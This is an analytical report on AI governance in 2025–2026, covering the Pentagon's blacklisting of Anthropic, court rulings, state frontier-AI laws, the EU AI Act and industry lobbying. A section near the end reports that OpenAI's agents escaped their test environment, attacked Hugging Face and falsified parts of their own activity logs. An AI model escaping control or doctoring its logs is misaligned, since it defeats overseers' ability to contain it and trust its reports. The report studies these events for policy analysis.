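The simplest way for a government to put pressure on an AI company is to insist on certain contract terms and buy elsewhere if the company refuses. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years, so ending it would have cost the company at most about $100 million a year. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. That order put the same pressure on every AI company that wanted the department's business.

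Agencies can also exclude a company from federal contracts altogether, usually through suspension or debarment. Federal regulations allow these for causes such as fraud or a serious breach of contract. The company gets notice and a chance to respond, and debarment usually lasts no more than three years. Under the regulations, exclusion is meant to protect the government, not to punish the company. Refusing a proposed contract term would not normally be grounds for it.

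Designating a company a supply-chain risk is quicker. Two laws provide for it, and Hegseth used both. Under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, the defense secretary can exclude a supplier from the department's national security systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), to do this the secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notify Congress. Section 3252 does not let him bar a company from other agencies or stop defense contractors from doing unrelated business with it.

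The other law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" an information technology product, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. A company normally has a right to be notified and to respond before the government excludes it, but Hegseth cited an urgent national security interest and acted at once.

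The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them ahead of others. Wilful disobedience can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Hegseth threatened to use the act to obtain Claude without Anthropic's restrictions. It is unclear whether the act allows this. Its regulations let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms.

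Companies need security clearances only for classified work. The department's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, when the two limits were already in force. The government can suspend or revoke a clearance, and courts have rarely questioned the merits of such decisions since the Supreme Court's 1988 ruling in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*. Neither Trump nor Hegseth mentioned Anthropic's clearance when they announced the ban on the company, but the ban left it with little classified work to use the clearance for.

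### From negotiation to blacklist

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The usage policy for these agencies was looser than the one for ordinary customers and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Under this pressure, Anthropic agreed to give up all but two of them before the dispute became public.

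Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December until 4 March. Their private exchanges stayed respectful, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, but both sides also argued in public. Amodei published an essay in January calling for a "hard line" against AI abuses within democracies. Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

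Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act. On 26 February Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

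At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as Defense. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Several agencies cut off access the same day.

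Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Sam Altman said it included human responsibility for the use of force and a prohibition on domestic mass surveillance, and that the department already reflected these principles in law and policy. By his description, OpenAI obtained wording close to what Anthropic had wanted, but tied to existing law, which Anthropic considered inadequate. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the deal's "safety layer" "safety theater".

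The paperwork for the designation came after the announcement. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo on 2 March, Hegseth signed the determinations on 3 March, and Anthropic received its notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

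Accounts differ on whether Anthropic lost its existing contracts. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* states that the department cancelled them, but government lawyers later argued in California that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The government's main argument is democratic. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress decides what those forces may lawfully do, whereas nobody elected Anthropic's executives. Hegseth accused them of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate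 without human involvement". On this view, a supplier's extra limits are redundant where the law already forbids a use, and elsewhere they let a private company overrule the people who make the law. The next supplier to claim that power might have values Anthropic's supporters dislike.

The other argument is that a commander who depends on a model needs to know it will work during an operation. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told officials at a meeting on 4 December to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to a limit. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. The Justice Department argued that Anthropic's position created uncertainty and could disable military systems mid-operation,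 according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor that becomes essential to a mission and then reserves control over lawful uses.

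Anthropic agreed that the department makes military decisions, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits, because it could not see how the military used Claude, and it could not change or shut down a model once the department had installed it. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the department that he had no objection to the operation.

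An "all lawful uses" clause lets those who make and interpret the law decide what the contract forbids. A new statute, legal opinion or administration can change the limit without anyone amending the contract. The government regards this as proper democratic control. For a company that thinks surveillance law has gaps, the clause means having no limit of its own on uses the law does not address.

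The democratic argument is a strong reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a much weaker one for stopping defence contractors from dealing with Anthropic at all, because a contractor that uses Claude for its payroll does not weaken the president's command of the army. Similarly, the reliability argument may justify removing Claude from weapons and intelligence systems, but it hardly justifies the Federal Housing Finance Agency's decision to drop Claude too.

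### Opposite rulings under two laws

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one for each law. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in California, temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the § 3252 designation. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend the § 4713 designation. The court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict.

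Lin made her ruling final on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a hearing. She also held that the government had misused § 3252, because a company that openly negotiates contract terms is not an adversary intent on sabotage. She relied largely on the government's own documents. Michael had written that the risk from Anthropic rose partly because the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war, a claim that the government's lawyers later stopped defending. Anthropic lost only its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and Lin stressed that the department could still choose another supplier.

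She also thought the government did not act as if it was really afraid. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security days before he called it a danger, and in April White House officials discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model. This argument is persuasive if the danger was sabotage, but less so if the danger was that Claude would refuse a task, since a buyer can badly want a product and still worry about the seller's conditions.

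On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the § 4713 designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the case depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and the majority counted this as manipulating the product, though it saw "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because the case involved national security. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read § 4713, like § 3252, as requiring malicious intent.

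The difference in wording explains most of the conflict between the courts, but they also disagree about motive. Lin found that the government acted because of Anthropic's public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit concluded that it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. The dates are consistent with both findings. Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei's public refusal and made it conditional on the contract, which supports the D.C. Circuit's conclusion. But Amodei had already been criticising the Pentagon's position in public for weeks, and Michael gave that criticism as a reason in his memo. A company might safely keep its limits by refusing in private if Lin is right, but not if the D.C. Circuit is right that refusal alone is enough to prompt government action.

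Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that a permanent injunction blocks the § 3252 designation and the related agency actions, but the Department of War can still use § 4713 to remove Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. Contractors have to act only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Other agencies may use Claude, and contractors may use it in business unrelated to the department.

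Neither ruling is final. The government planned to appeal Lin's decision (Stanciuc, 2026, *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (quoted in The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The petition was still pending on 20 November, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

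The majority's reading could also affect safeguards against catastrophic misuse, because training a model to refuse help with biological weapons also builds a restriction into the product. The court accepted as evidence the CDC's complaint about a commercial model that refused a public health agency's questions. An agency would still have to show that it had reasonable national security concerns about a particular refusal. But a developer that sells to the military now has a reason to train fewer refusals into its models, or to make a separate version for the government, as Anthropic already does.

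### Limits that OpenAI and Google changed themselves

In January 2024, OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" applications from its usage policy but kept a general rule against using its tools to harm people or develop weapons. A spokesperson said that OpenAI wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. The company also said that some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The wish to do such work explains the deletion better than the wish for clarity, since "military and warfare" was already clear. In June 2025, OpenAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

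In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. In February 2025 it removed both promises from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI, and that companies and governments that shared democratic values should build AI that "supports national security". In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but does not rule out any particular use.

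| | OpenAI, January 2024 | Google, February 2025 | Anthropic, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit at stake | All military and warfare uses | Weapons, and surveillance against international norms | Remaining restrictions on military use |
| What the company did | Deleted it, but kept a rule against harm and weapons | Deleted it | Gave up most, kept two |
| Main reason given | Clearer rules, useful security work | Global competition, support for democracies | For the two it kept: unreliable models and outdated law |
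| Public government threat | None | None | Designation, exclusion and compulsion |

OpenAI and Google changed their rules without any known threat. The prospect of government business may have persuaded them, although neither company has said so. The Pentagon resorted to threats only against a company that had already agreed to most of its demands and refused the rest.

### Why Anthropic could refuse

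Anthropic could initially afford to refuse because it could lose the Pentagon's $100 million a year and carry on, but Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings was aimed at its other customers. The company estimated that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least twenty times the contract's annual value. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the ban. Lin's first injunction came after 27 days, so Anthropic's strong growth later in 2026 does not show that it could have withstood the whole boycott. Other income makes it possible for a company to keep a limit but does not give it a reason to do so. Google, which is far richer than Anthropic, dropped its pledge without being threatened.

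Anthropic's finances do not fully reflect how much legal protection helped the company. American law forbids the government to punish a company for its speech, though it does not guarantee any company a government contract. Anthropic could prove retaliation in Lin's court partly because Trump and Hegseth had announced their reasons on social media. The same protection does not help a company that changes its policy before anyone threatens it, because that company has no retaliation to challenge in court.

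The Pentagon had more leverage over Anthropic because rival companies were willing to supply it. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had other vendors, and OpenAI made a deal within days. But Anthropic regained some leverage when it developed Mythos. By mid-April the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun to use the model, less than two months after Trump wrote that the government did not need or want the company's technology. A strong product can therefore protect a company's limits, but only while rivals cannot match it.

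Staff and public support for Anthropic was broad but came after the refusal, so it cannot have caused it. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief for Anthropic in a personal capacity, although OpenAI had just taken the Pentagon's business. Former service secretaries, 149 former judges, technology trade groups and Catholic theologians also supported the company. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket lists one outside brief for the government, from Thayer, yet the government won that case. Google's experience suggests that employee pressure fades, since staff protests led to its 2018 pledge but did not stop the company from dropping it seven years later.

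Anthropic's two limits have survived in its usage policy, but they restrict less and less of what the Pentagon does as the department replaces Claude with other models. Whether those models carry out mass surveillance or control weapons now depends on the law, on the department's own policies and on its contracts with Anthropic's rivals, which outsiders can seldom read.

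## Laws, changes of government and lobbying

Binding rules should last longer than a company's own promises, but how much longer depends on who can end them. A new president can revoke a predecessor's order alone, in a day, whereas repealing a statute takes a new majority in the legislature. A statute can also lose its force without being repealed. A higher level of government may override it (pre-emption), legislators may postpone its start, or officials may not enforce it.

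### Biden's order and what followed

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth later threatened to use against Anthropic, to make developers report very large training runs, their safety test results and how they protected model weights. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when Trump took office on 20 January 2025. Trump revoked the order that day. The Republican platform had promised the repeal six months earlier, so the change of government almost certainly caused it.

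The federal AI Safety Institute continued after the order ended, but its job changed. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It still tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical risks. It now also assesses foreign AI systems and opposes foreign regulation that it considers burdensome for American companies. Congress had never written the institute's purpose into law, so the department could change it without a vote.

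In June 2026, Trump restored part of the old policy by ordering a voluntary system for government scrutiny of frontier models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes this as an apparent reaction to the models' hacking abilities. The administration had ended compulsory reporting and now wanted some of the same information, but it let developers refuse to provide it.

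### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces its main terms. Each company promises to:

- monitor its models during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack other systems "in unintended ways"
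- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work
- have an independent auditor or evaluator assess them
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing all this.

The signatories will also meet to agree on standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass their audits without meeting the same standard.

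The accord has no enforcement mechanism. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and Trump called it morally binding. According to its text, it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. The 2023 White House commitments had no enforcement either, but Wang and colleagues could score them from public documents. None of the accord's four layers requires a company to publish anything, so a company could keep or break most of it without outsiders finding out.

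### Attempts to override state laws

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so state laws are the main binding rules. The industry and the Trump administration have tried to remove them in several ways. The most direct was a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a 2025 budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

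Trump then tried to act without Congress. Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also denied states with "onerous" AI laws some of the money left over from a federal broadband programme. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to override state laws. His objection to the order is well founded, because a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order.

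But the administration can still discourage states from passing or keeping laws. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back. In May, Colorado replaced its AI Act, which covered AI used in decisions such as hiring, with a law based mostly on giving people notice. xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the old law, but no court had ruled. The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but they can't fully explain it, since Colorado's governor had asked for revisions when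 he signed the original in 2024.

Bills in Congress have become less restrictive toward the states. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June on a House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Within two weeks, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states had signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze of this kind. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would bar states from placing new duties on developers in just three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, though these are also the main subjects of the states' frontier AI laws.

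The Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November. Sixteen days later, Trahan published an outline that turns the federal rules into a minimum, so stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. The election gave her the means to do that, although the summer's hacking incidents had also strengthened the case for stricter rules.

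Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats from January. That is enough to block federal pre-emption of state laws, but short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate in the Senate and the two-thirds of each house needed to override a veto. Existing state laws may survive because neither party can replace them.

The industry's case for a single national rule has some force. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told a panel in December that inconsistent state rules would burden small businesses most. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) also reports Fiefia's reply that three years of pre-emption is "a lifetime in AI". Pre-emption would also make safety rules more vulnerable to the next change of government, because if Congress displaced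 the state laws and later weakened its own, no other American rule would remain.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, would have required developers to undergo yearly outside audits and to be able to shut their models down. It drew formal opposition from 165 companies and organisations, and eight of the state's members of Congress told Governor Gavin Newsom that the dangers were "hypothetical". Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and commissioned a report from AI experts.

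The state senator behind it, Scott Wiener, based SB 53 on that report. His office presented the new bill as a way to codify the companies' voluntary commitments and create a "level playing field", according to a California State Senate press release. Legislators weakened the bill twice in the weeks before they passed it. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) compares the drafts:

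| Provision | Earlier draft | Law as signed, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest fine | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Audits by outsiders | Required | Not required |
| Theft of or tampering with model weights | Reportable if it could create a safety risk | Reportable only after death or injury |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees, contractors, board members and officers | Employees in critical safety roles |
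| Deaths or serious injuries that make a catastrophe | 100 | More than 50 |

Only the last change made the law stricter.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. They may redact trade secrets from what they publish, and the law gives no official the right to see the redacted text.

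A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. The developer could therefore loosen a testing requirement on the first of the month, release a model under the looser rule on the tenth and publish its justification on the thirtieth. The justification would still be useful to anyone tracking the developer's commitments, but it would come too late to influence that release.

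The law is stricter than the companies' competitor clauses on one point. It doesn't count dangers from information that people can already find elsewhere, unless the other source is an AI model. So a developer cannot claim that its model poses no catastrophic risk under the law merely because a rival's model gives the same information. The developer may still release a model that poses such a risk, but it must describe how it deals with the risk and do what it has described.

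National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that only the attorney general can sue to enforce the act's duties, apart from those protecting whistleblowers. An attorney general who chose not to sue could therefore make most of the law ineffective without a repeal.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill was stricter than California's, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences and a right for officials to read most of what companies redacted. In September, San Francisco Public Press suggested that it might have withstood industry lobbying better than California's. But Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble California's. The amendments cut the maximum fines to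 $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's.

Illinois has followed with SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three states' laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Hochul signed RAISE the same month Trump issued his order against state AI laws, so the threat of lawsuits and lost broadband money did not stop her. But the three states have settled on the least demanding version of the idea, which mainly requires companies to disclose what they do.

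### What happened when OpenAI's agents broke out

SB 53 had been in force for half a year when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

The law's definitions make that understandable. A critical safety incident involves death or injury, harm from a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The agents' conduct comes closest to the last of these, since they had falsified parts of their own activity logs. But the deception must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the law excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether any company was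 complying with the law.

Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He was running for Congress at the time and had good reason to defend his first bill, but its yearly audits might at least have found the weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment. Newsom has since signed two bills meant to strengthen AI safeguards and an order calling for research into a "kill switch" for AI agents (CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). SB 1047 would have required a kill switch two years earlier. Wiener also predicted that mandatory audits could return under the next governor (Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*). A change of government could therefore also make the rules stricter.

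The attack did lead to enforcement, mostly under older, more general laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI. Singh, in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*, reports that the FTC was investigating several developers and that Iowa's attorney general was leading 15 states in seeking information from OpenAI. Those states included Alabama, Arkansas, Texas and Utah, so some of the pressure came from states run by the president's party.

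California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control, yet missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. Bonta wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up any profits from the practices, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that every major developer faces the same problem and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

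If the court accepts the claim about misleading assurances, voluntary safety statements will carry a legal risk even where no AI law requires them. Companies might then keep their promises more carefully, but they might also make fewer or vaguer ones.

The suit is also evidence that governments will sometimes act against companies they depend on. California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). California sued even though few governments have more to lose. One reason may be that Californians elect the attorney general separately from the governor, who has to balance the budget.

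### Europe's duties and the delay

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, to keep technical documentation, give information to the businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

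A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers companies a way to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Both companies must still obey the Act, but they have to show in some other way that they do. Signatories must also give the EU's AI Office their frameworks without redactions, which California does not receive.

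For the first year, the European Commission could not punish anyone for breaking these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, examine models, order developers to withdraw models from the market, and impose fines. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, too short a time for a contested case to go from a document request to a fine.

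| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE as amended | EU, models with systemic risk | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay | None |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |
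| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission | Nobody |

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 averaged about $1 million every eight minutes. At that rate, 3% of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion.

In 2026 the EU postponed part of the AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. The delay applies to high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. It does not apply to the duties on developers of general-purpose models, even when their models are used inside high-risk systems. The rules for most high-risk systems were due in August 2026 and will now apply from December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, will apply from August 2028.

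### How market power reaches legislators

Campaign money is the most visible channel of industry influence. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Meta set up its own fund for California with $20 million. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that OpenAI had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with links to the Democrats, who control California's government. In Brussels, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl put the digital industry's annual lobbying spending at €151 million in 2025, up from €113 million two years earlier. That total covers all digital policy, not just AI.

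All this money arrived while legislators were weakening SB 53, but nobody has traced a specific deletion to any company. Wiener's spokesman said the changes came from talks that included the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. When San Francisco Public Press asked who had made the individual edits, his staff said they could not answer. Newsom had also vetoed a stricter bill the year before, so Wiener had reason to soften this one regardless of the lobbying.

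Companies also appeal to national competition and economic growth, arguments that can persuade legislators who take none of their money. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, opposed SB 53, arguing that America does best in economic competition and national security with nationwide rules. The trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, a figure that rests on the group's own assumptions.

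The American government has made some of the industry's arguments in Europe. In April 2025 the Trump administration wrote to the European Commission to oppose the Code of Practice, which the Commission published anyway. That November, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to looser digital rules. The Commission had proposed the Omnibus delay five days before, so this demand cannot explain the delay, though earlier threats might.

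The delay also has good explanations within Europe. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply with the high-risk rules were late, and large European companies, including Airbus and ASML, had asked for a two-year pause. American pressure should have had the most effect on the duties for general-purpose models, which fall mainly on American companies, yet the EU kept those on schedule.

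Industry lobbyists lose fairly often. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 despite CCIA's request for a veto, and only one senator backed the federal moratorium. Voters have also started to care about AI. In an NBC exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues, more than half said AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice of candidates. The industry has had the most success out of public view, through late amendments to bills that were going to pass anyway.

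### Laws that companies wanted

Some companies supported these laws. Anthropic gave Wiener's office technical advice on SB 53 and was the only large developer to endorse it publicly before Newsom signed. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. OpenAI had opposed both of Wiener's bills, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI have given hundreds of thousands of dollars to Wiener's campaign for Congress. AI companies therefore do not all take the same position on regulation, and an incident such as the hack can change a company's position within weeks.

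SB 53's revenue test mostly prevents the law from protecting established companies against newcomers. Such companies are often suspected of wanting regulation for that protection, because a large developer can easily afford a compliance department that would ruin a start-up. When Newsom signed the law, its heavier duties covered five companies. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish a basic report and disclose incidents, but the law costs the largest developers much more than it costs their potential challengers.

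More likely, the companies help to set the standard at what they already do. Anthropic had a safety framework for two years before California required one, so it gave up little by supporting the requirement, and its rivals had to meet it too. As with the easy treaties that Downs and colleagues describe, compliance then proves little. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three days after legislators removed compulsory audits from the bill, so its endorsement did not commit it to supporting them. The timing doesn't show that the company wanted the audits removed, and it has since promised to admit outside evaluators.

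A modest law can also give opponents an argument against a stricter one. In 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or international frameworks as complying with California's rules. The first version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from regulating the three areas it covered. Under either provision, companies could loosen their duties nationwide by weakening only one set of rules.

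Governments also depend on a small pool of experts, many of whom move between policy and industry. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) sets out how California could put SB 53 into practice, including which companies it should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Another writer went to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. These moves don't show that anyone's advice was biased, but officials who judge a developer's framework often need help from people who have worked for a developer or may soon do so. The companies can also pay these experts far more than the state can.

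## Agreements between rival states

California can sue OpenAI, and the EU can fine any developer that sells models there, but neither can make a Chinese company test a model it uses only in China. That would take an agreement between governments, and no court or police force could make the governments keep it. Most treaties let a member leave lawfully by giving notice. They last only while their members prefer to stay, and a state that has become stronger or weaker may change its mind.

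Three treaties from the last century went through large shifts in power. Two ended when a major party left, and the third now includes every country.

### Battleships in fixed proportions

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five naval powers stopped a race to build battleships. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and the five agreed not to start any for ten years, with a few exceptions. The Americans and British also promised not to fortify many of their Pacific islands any further, which made Japan safer with its smaller fleet.

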